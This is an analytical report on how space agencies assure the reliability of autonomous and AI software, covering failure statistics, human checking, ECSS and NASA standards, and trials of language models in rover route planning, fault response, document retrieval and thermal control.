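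A reliability argument still has to allow for being wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the fact that nobody can be certain of a reliability claim, and they expect expert judgement to remain part of such arguments. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails if that judgement is wrong. In the worst case it would then always fail, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as about one in 100, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt.

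A safety case is more persuasive than a clean record alone because it can include reasons to expect the record to continue. Critics can also challenge specific steps in its argument. But a safety case can't make up for missing evidence, and one that omits a way the system could fail would look much like a sound one.

### After a change

All of this evidence describes a particular program in particular conditions. When an engineer changes a rule, the hours logged before the change no longer count in full. The new rule may work better in the case that prompted it but worse in another, and it can interact with rules that nobody changed. One late, poorly tested change to a setting helped end DART's mission.

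Littlewood and Strigini hold that engineers working on safety-critical software must run a repaired program for a long time too, to be sure the repair has not introduced a new fault. They report that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make the software worse as better.

This objection applies to the Onboard Planner's record, because the planner did not have its full set of abilities until about May 2024. If only the roughly 450 sols since then count, the bound loosens from one event every 219 sols to one every 150. The earlier sols should probably count for something, because much of the scheduling and heating code was the same, but they should not count in full.

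Retraining a model is a bigger change than editing one rule because it can alter the response to many inputs at once, including ones the engineers didn't mean to affect. A model can also become less reliable without being changed. ECSS gives the example of an image sensor that wears out until its pictures are darker than any in the training data. Even a perfect description of how the spacecraft responds becomes wrong if an engine fails.

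ECSS recommends monitoring a model throughout its life and keeping old versions. Engineers can run a new version beside the old one and compare their outputs while the spacecraft acts only on the old one's. They can also give the new version a small share of the cases and increase that share gradually. ECSS advises against letting most models retrain themselves in space and prefers retraining on the ground, where people can repeat earlier tests.

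These methods suit routine decisions. A new anomaly detector can run in the background for a month and produce thousands of answers to compare, but a new procedure for a leaking oxygen tank might run that way for ten years without a leak occurring to test it.

### What a human check is worth

A program needs less evidence of reliability when someone checks its advice before acting on it, because that person can catch some of the errors. Suppose the advice is wrong once in 100 cases. If people catch 90 percent of the errors, one case in 1,000 goes wrong. If they catch half, one in 200 does. The students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment caught 24 of 42 false diagnoses, which is closer to half.

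Testing also becomes much easier. Engineers need about 3,000 cases without an error to show directly that a program errs no more than once in 1,000 cases, but only about 300 to show that it errs no more than once in 100. They can then give controllers 29 false diagnoses, and if the controllers catch every one, the result supports a catch rate of at least 90 percent. So about 330 tests could support nearly the same claim as 3,000, with slightly less overall confidence.

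This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to catch every error. But the cases a program gets wrong may also be hard for its user to judge, for the same reason that different versions of a program fail on the same inputs. The table below shows a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases with 100 errors. A checker catches 99 percent of the 90 easy errors but only 9 percent of the 10 hard ones, or 90 percent overall.

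| | Errors | Missed by one checker | Missed by two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 90 | 0.9 | Almost none |
| Hard errors | 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Total if the second checker caught 90 percent of what the first missed | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The second checker hardly helps, because both people miss the same hard cases. About one case in 1,200 goes wrong, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. If half of the errors on a real mission were hard ones, a single checker's catch rate would fall from 90 to 54 percent, even though the checker was just as careful.

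Two people looking at the same misleading sensor are an extreme case of checks that can fail together. A specialist with separate data, such as the pressure in the helium supply, is more likely to catch an error that the program missed. To make the check effective, an agency should therefore give the controller information the program does not use and time to study it.

People also reject good advice. In the same 10,000 cases, 9,900 pieces of advice are right. If the checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, the check adds 99 mistakes, more than the 90 errors it caught. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rejecting a correct recommendation to point a camera does little harm, but SOHO's controllers lost the spacecraft after rejecting a sensor that was reading correctly.

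### What the European guidance asks for

Space agencies know they cannot wait for enough failure-free operating hours. Their assurance rules mostly specify what analysis and testing engineers must do, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse. The current European software standard, which ECSS (2025) revised in April 2025, covers ground systems as well as spacecraft and launchers, so moving a program from orbit to a control room does not exempt it.

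ECSS sorts software into four classes, from A for the most critical to D for the least. The class depends on the worst result of a failure and on whether something else could compensate for it:

| Worst result of a failure | No backup | With a suitable backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |
| Minor effects | D | D |

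The backup may be hardware, other software or an operational procedure that people carry out. Backup software has to meet the standard of the higher class, so engineers can't make a poorly tested program acceptable by adding a second one. A human procedure has to meet separate requirements, but it lowers the class by one step regardless of the share of errors people would catch.

If a learned program controls cabin pressure and its only backup is a human controller who could correct it in time, the program belongs in class B. Running it without the controller moves it to class A, which the machine-learning handbook does not cover. But engineers could keep the unattended program in class B by adding an independent pressure valve, so the backup does not have to be a person.

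The handbook mainly covers learned models, but ECSS warns that a very large set of rules can become just as unpredictable. It recommends AI-specific checks for programs whose behaviour depends on user input and whose logic does not fit easily into a decision tree. By that test, an expert system with hundreds of interacting rules could need much the same checks as a neural network, even though an engineer can read every rule.

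ECSS's main practical advice is to put the model inside a "safety cage", which is simpler software or hardware that monitors the model and blocks or replaces any output that could lead to a catastrophe. ECSS summarizes the principle as "Do not mitigate ML [machine learning] with more ML". For a model that measures the distance to another spacecraft during a rendezvous, a conventional calculation would supply a range of plausible distances. If the model's estimate fell outside that range, the spacecraft could ignore the estimate or back away.

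The cage often consists of a few fixed rules, so something like a very small expert system can do the job. The handbook cites Elektra, a railway signalling system described in 1991, in which a rule-based expert system checked whether commands from separate software were suitable. That job is critical, so expert systems can do more than advise. But checking one command against known limits is much easier than working out why a cooling loop is cold.

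The safety cage must not share the model's weaknesses. DART's collision-avoidance function had this flaw because it relied on the same faulty position data as the system it was guarding. For class B programs, ECSS advises limiting the power, memory and data connections that the model and its cage share.

The handbook is guidance, and ECSS says its older software requirements suit deterministic programs, not learned ones. ECSS (2025) listed a full standard on machine learning among its planned documents. As a step towards extending the handbook, an ESA project has developed checks for three uses, including detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry.

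None of this requires engineers to demonstrate a numerical failure rate for learned software. Other industries also struggle to demonstrate such rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidance from around 1991 was more cautious. According to Littlewood and Strigini, designers were never to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection if they needed higher reliability.

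### NASA's tests and the crew's override

For safety-critical software, NASA's current software engineering requirements (NASA, 2022) include tests that exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition can change the result by itself. They also forbid designs in which a single software action can set off a known hazard. A separate standard on assurance and safety, which NASA created in 2020 by merging two older ones, helps projects decide which software is critical.

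Such tests would find a rule that never takes effect or a condition that makes no difference. Like the program that checked ONCOCIN's rules, they start from the conditions already in the code, so they cannot find a condition the programmer forgot. They are a sensible minimum for software that commands a spacecraft, but they do not measure how often it will fail.

Under NASA's human-rating requirements for spacecraft that carry people, the crew must be able to override automation by hand unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The spacecraft must also be able to keep its vital functions going without help from the ground. So NASA expects software to act by itself in some emergencies, but wants the crew to be able to take over.

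More evidence could satisfy a requirement for testing but not the override rule, which would require a manual control even for a program with a perfect record. An agency's decision to keep a person in charge of software therefore indicates how much it trusts the program only if the decision comes from a rule about evidence.

Engineers often give both reliability and responsibility as reasons not to run these systems unattended. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rule out a fully autonomous agent for looking after a satellite's power supply because the work requires high reliability, "non-transferable responsibility" and absolute human control. Better test results might eventually meet the reliability requirement, but the other two would remain.

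People can be responsible for software without approving its every command, though. The operators of the German satellite Heinrich Hertz chose the conditions under which their ground software may act at night, and they remain answerable for what it does. Engineers likewise set the conditions for fault protection and answer for its actions. An agency can let software act alone and still name the person who allowed it, provided that person had enough evidence to make the decision and the power to reverse it.

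## Trials of language models in spacecraft operations

In December 2025, a language model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, and engineers checked the plans before sending them. A language model is a program that learns to generate text from huge amounts of existing text, and many can also interpret pictures. Nobody has to write its rules by hand, so it might handle cases that no specialist foresaw, where expert systems are weakest. Researchers have begun to test language models on spacecraft work, mostly in simulation.

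### Two drives on Mars

Rover drivers normally plan a route by studying pictures of the ground and marking waypoints, places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they usually put these no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives of 8 and 10 December, JPL's engineers gave the job to Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The two organisations' accounts, JPL's and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, describe these steps:

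1. Engineers gave Claude data and advice from years of driving rovers.
2. Claude examined pictures from orbit and measurements of the slopes, and picked out bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then reviewed its own draft and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for an earlier pair of rovers.
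5. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of Perseverance and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions.
6. Engineers reviewed the route, changed parts of it and sent it to Mars.

The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Anthropic describes the engineers' changes as minor. In the one example it gives, part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the engineers the ripples more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

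JPL's announcement gives a different impression, describing the AI as using the same imagery as human planners and creating the route without their input. Anthropic's account is more believable on this point because it is more specific and the company admits that its own product was missing some data. The example therefore doesn't show that Claude reasoned badly, since a human driver with only the orbital pictures might have drawn the same route.

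The half a million variables describe one simulated drive at a time, not half a million separate drives. A simulation like this can reveal a command that the rover's software cannot carry out or a waypoint on a slope that is too steep, but not a sand ripple that is missing from its model of the ground. Engineers needed a separate source of information to detect such ripples, and the rover's own cameras provided it.

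### Who decided what

In the "AI-planned drive", Claude planned the route but did not drive the rover. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a presentation by the chief technologist of NASA's science directorate, distinguishes three abilities: stopping before a rock, steering around hazards, and following a route from a language model. Perseverance had been doing the first two for years without a language model. The last column below is a judgement based on the two accounts and on how the rover normally drives.

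| Decision | Who or what made it | What could still catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put the waypoints | Claude | The simulation, the engineers and the rover |
| Whether to change the route | Engineers | The rover, by steering away or stopping |
| Whether to send the commands | Engineers | The rover, by steering away or stopping |
| How to get from one waypoint to the next | The rover's navigation software | The rover's own hazard checks, but nobody on Earth in time |

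Claude's role was close to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests one option. Only the rover's own navigation software acted without approval.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail. Even if 78 percent of them failed, two out of two would succeed about one time in 20. The engineers had also corrected the route, so the drives tested Claude and its checkers together. JPL could learn much more by having Claude plan several hundred drives that Perseverance has already made, then asking rover drivers to mark any dangerous waypoints without telling them who had drawn them.

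The engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time it takes to plan a route, which is a good reason to use it even if people approve every route. But the saving depends on drivers spending less time on each route, and a driver who has approved 200 good ones may check the next less carefully. In experiments with diagnostic aids, students and pilots made that kind of mistake after far fewer correct answers from the aid.

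### The same wrong answer three times

Diagnosing a fault and choosing a response is closer to what expert systems were built for. In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, De Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on ten simulated emergencies, mostly involving spacecraft but also underwater vehicles. Each model received a description of the fault that included numerical data, the signal delay to Earth, the time available and a fixed list of options. It had to choose one option and give a confidence level.

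The researchers put each question to each model three times at each of two randomness settings, for 180 answers in all. At the less random setting, Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in eight of the ten emergencies, Qwen3 in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five.

The models' answers were much more consistent than accurate. De Curtò and colleagues report a stability of 0.989, meaning that 89 of 90 answers matched the same model's most common choice. Yet 11 of the 30 choices were wrong. An operator who checked a model by repeating a question would nearly always get the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

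The models' confidence was no more useful, averaging 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones. In one emergency, the clocks in a swarm of tiny satellites near Jupiter had drifted. Llama and Qwen3 chose to correct them immediately, with a confidence of 0.92. The right decision was to tolerate the drift, because a correction would have taken eight minutes and lost more science than it saved. In another emergency, a buoy floating on Saturn's moon Titan had 10 percent less power than it needed, and DeepSeek kept choosing to continue all of the buoy's scientific work.

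De Curtò and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote among several answers. Voting among one model's repeated answers would have changed almost nothing, because those answers hardly ever differed. A vote among the three models would have helped with the buoy if the other two had chosen correctly, but not with the clocks, where two of the three made the same mistake. Separately written versions of a conventional program often make the same mistakes too.

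Ten questions are too few to rank the models, because a score of eight out of ten is consistent with a true success rate of about 44 to 97 percent. The researchers also calculated the correct answers themselves, and they plan to have specialists check a larger set.

A more serious weakness is that the test could not reward a model for correctly choosing to stop and wait. A simple program that always chose the most cautious option scored zero, so that option was never the right one. On a real spacecraft, going into safe mode is often the best response to a fault that nobody understands.

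### Finding the right page

Language models could also help controllers find information in documents. A European design report for a single mission is typically 200 or 300 pages long, so a controller facing an alarm may not find the relevant paragraph in time. In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer the controller's question.

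In *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations*, Belo, Guimarães and Soares (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 60 questions that the European Space Agency had prepared about its missions. With only its general knowledge, the model answered three correctly. When they gave it the right passage mixed in with four irrelevant ones, it answered 56 correctly.

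This large improvement shows that a model can be useful without learning a mission's facts beforehand. But the researchers made sure the model always had the right passage. If a search found that passage for only 90 percent of questions, and the model did as badly on the rest as it did with no documents, the model would get roughly 85 percent right.

Three of the four errors involved passages that did not name the mission. One question, for example, asked for the size of the solar array on ATHENA, a planned X-ray telescope. The passage gave a total of 30 square metres but did not mention ATHENA, so the model replied that the documents did not contain the answer. In the fourth error, the question asked who had supported a study, and the model named the bodies that had requested and paid for it.

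A controller can easily deal with a reply that the answer is not in the documents, but the wrong list of organisations looks like a good answer, as MYCIN's advice on cholera did. Belo and colleagues suggest labelling each passage with details such as the mission's name, which would probably fix most of the refusals. They consider 60 questions enough for an indication but not a firm result.

None of the questions required a diagnosis. A document assistant could have found the temperature limits that controllers used when the Space Station's cooling loop failed in 2013, but no document contained the reason the loop was still cold.

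### Rules written by a model

In *GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote something very like an expert system. The model controlled a spacecraft that had to get close to a target while avoiding a guard, in a version of Kerbal Space Program, a computer game with fairly realistic orbital motion.

A fast model flew the spacecraft. Between flights, a more powerful model analyzed the records and edited a "playbook" of rules in plain English. Many rules had conditions, such as a distance to the guard, and the fast model received those rules only when their conditions were met. In every scenario, the more powerful model identified the same mistake in its first update: the spacecraft kept chasing the target while the guard closed in. The new rules required the spacecraft to stop the chase and thrust sideways.

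The table compares the best playbook with a simple fixed rule for heading towards the target. The score combines the distance to the target with a penalty for getting near the guard, and lower is better.

| Guard's behaviour | Best playbook (thousands) | Fixed rule (thousands) | Clear gain over the model without a playbook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases the spacecraft | 72 | 37 | Yes |
| Switches between chasing and defending | 85 | 16 | No |
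| Stays near the target and blocks | 51 | 29,200 | Yes |
| Defends the target in another way | 35 | 16,200 | Yes |

The playbook did far better when the guard defended the target, because heading straight in failed badly. When the guard gave chase, the fixed rule did better, without using a language model. An agency should therefore compare a language model with both the simplest program that could do the job and an untrained version of the same model.

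More editing did not always improve the playbook. In the third scenario, the third revision was the best, and the fourth scored more than 150 times worse. Some of that difference may be chance, because a few captures by the guard can dominate an average. But it resembles the old problem with rule bases, where a change that fixes one case can break another. Carrasco and colleagues handled this by keeping several versions and favouring those that scored well over complete flights in the game, where a bad version risked only a simulated spacecraft.

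An engineer can read the rules, which is an advantage over a model's hidden reasoning. But the rules were learned from the same encounters that the researchers then used for the test. Carrasco and colleagues did not report how a playbook learned against one kind of guard would do against another, so the results show learning from repetition more than an ability to handle surprises.

Specialised software beat language models in another planning test. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) describes a set of problems from January 2026 in which models had to schedule ground stations and Earth-observation satellites. The models broke constraints in long schedules, struggled with the number of possible combinations and lost track of how the satellites moved. They received no worked examples, whereas JPL gave Claude a lot of guidance before the Mars drives, and newer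 models may well do better. Still, an operator has little reason to let a language model calculate a schedule when a conventional planner can do it. The model could instead turn a controller's request into a problem for the planner to solve.

### Advice aboard the Space Station

Of the five studies of language models' performance, only the one on thermal control produced results from space. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) reports a September 2025 trial on a computer mounted outside the International Space Station. The computer had to do as much processing as possible without exceeding 57°C, a safe limit for the equipment.

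A program that had learned by trial and error controlled the processor directly. A small language model periodically received a summary of the controller's performance and recommended how much the controller should experiment with new actions. The model could not change the processor's speed itself, and the controller kept running while the model produced its recommendation.

| Trial | Average times over the limit in 24 hours | Average processor use |
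|---|---|---|
| On the ground, controller alone | 89 | 16% |
| On the ground, advice based on 60 minutes | 51 | 16% |
| In space, controller alone | 66 | 40% |
| In space, advice based on 15 minutes | 82 | 23% |
| In space, advice based on 90 minutes | 22 | 48% |

The Station circles Earth in about 90 minutes, roughly half in sunlight and half in shadow. The language model took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to reply. With a 15-minute window of data, its advice could describe a computer heating up in the sun but arrive after the Station had gone into shadow. The model summarised a whole orbit when the window was 90 minutes, and the next orbit was usually similar.

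This explanation makes sense, but the numbers are uncertain. The published averages suggest that each arrangement was run about three times, and the results varied a lot between runs. The 24 percent rise in violations with the shorter window could easily be due to chance. The 66 percent fall with the longer window is better supported, though a few more runs could change its size considerably.

It is also unclear how much the language model itself contributed. Mousist's instructions already contained rules for choosing the setting. For example, if the processor spent more than 60 percent of its time close to the limit without exceeding it, the model was to reduce the experimenting. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these rules almost instantly, but the trial did not compare the model with such a program.

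The delays also cast doubt on whether a spacecraft could run the models from the simulated emergencies on board. De Curtò and colleagues took the models' average reply time of 1.96 seconds as a sign that it could, but the models were running on a commercial computing service on Earth. ASTREA's model had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 70 billion for the best of the three in the simulations, and it still needed minutes on hardware fit for space. Mousist ran it on only one of the computer's 16 cores, so a better setup would be faster. For now, though, designers of onboard systems must often choose between a small model and slow replies.

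### Longer tasks and rare failures

Most of these trials used small or fairly old models, so the latest models may have overtaken the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

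This is very fast progress, but a spacecraft operator needs to know about much higher success rates than 50 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of its work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then:

0.5^(t/27)

At that rate, it would have a 50 percent chance of completing a 27-hour task but would be 99.9 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

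The same calculation can support optimism. A model that was 99.9 percent reliable on 27-hour tasks would succeed half the time on tasks of about 18,700 hours. That length is between nine and ten doublings away, so if the trend continued, models would reach it in less than three years.

The assumption behind both figures is probably wrong, however, because failures are not spread evenly across tasks. In the simulated emergencies, a model usually got a case right every time or wrong every time. A model with an average success rate of 99.9 percent could still misdiagnose one dangerous fault, such as a slow leak in the oxygen supply, every time. METR's tasks also come largely from software work, where a program can often check the answer. Operators cannot check a diagnosis as quickly when their only evidence is a cooling loop that stays cold.

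So as language models improve, it makes sense to repeat these trials and expect better scores. But the rare cases still have to be tested, which takes thousands of diagnoses.

### Guessing and declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often each model guesses instead of declining to respond on factual questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

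If two models could each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions, the one with a guessing rate of 59 percent would give about 12 wrong answers and leave eight questions unanswered. The other, with a rate of 4 percent, would give about one wrong answer and leave 19 unanswered. A controller using the first model would have to find 12 errors among 92 confident replies.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more careful. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed more often. The models ran at different effort settings and the questions were not about spacecraft, so these rates would not carry over directly to a control room. But they show that an agency has to measure guessing separately from accuracy. A test with a fixed list of options, like the ten emergencies, cannot measure guessing unless "I don't know" is one of the options.

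### Ready or not

Tremper (2026) argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep human travellers safe. A version for younger readers, *AI ... in space!* (Tremper, 2026), calls AI "too finicky and prone to mistakes" to manage a whole ship. *Space tech* (2026), a Science News newsletter for investors, supports this view, arguing that AI models do badly with unprecedented events, that such events are common in space, and that a single mistake can destroy a spacecraft or kill its crew. It recommends that AI do the heavy computing while people keep the final decision.

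Martin Halliwell, a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, argued the opposite in an August article on Space.com. His author page there lists it under the headline "AI is ready to run spacecraft. Is the space industry ready for it?" Halliwell is now a partner in a firm that invests in space companies, so he has an interest in the outcome.

Halliwell bases his main argument on the scale of satellite operations. One company can operate thousands of satellites, and a satellite in low orbit may be in contact with a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Even a medium-sized fleet can receive dozens of collision warnings a day. If people had to examine each warning, approve a response and send it up, the response could reach the satellite hours later. Software also has to keep recalculating which satellite serves which area, and he thinks fixed-rule systems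 can no longer keep up.

Space.com replaced the article with a significantly revised version on 7 August. In the new version, *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, Halliwell writes that "None of this replaces human oversight" and describes operators who set the rules, review anomalies and can step in. This is much closer to Science News's position than the original headline was.

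Halliwell and Tremper still disagree mostly because they are writing about different jobs. Most of Halliwell's examples are routine decisions, such as routing data, that software makes thousands of times, so operators can learn quickly from mistakes. Tremper is writing about a ship with people on board and a problem nobody has seen before. Halliwell's closest example to that is a US Air Force demonstration in which a neural network controlled a satellite's orientation with no person involved. This is a critical job, since losing control of orientation destroyed Lewis and Hitomi, but Halliwell does not report how long the network was in control or what faults occurred.

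Science News's claim about unprecedented events is plausible but needs better evidence. None of the trials above gave a leading 2026 model both an unforeseen fault and the full telemetry to investigate it. Such a trial would be easy to run on old telemetry recordings if the accident report was not in the model's training data.

Others in the industry think the evidence problem is exaggerated. SatNews (2026) quotes Ghonhee Lee of Katalyst Space, which was then preparing a spacecraft to dock by itself with NASA's Swift observatory, a satellite not designed for docking. Lee did not think trust was the limiting factor, and cited cruise missiles as proof that engineers know how to validate autonomous systems. Cruise missiles do show this for a job that engineers can define in advance, but each flight lasts hours at most, the makers can test many copies, and the missile does not have to repair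 itself or return.
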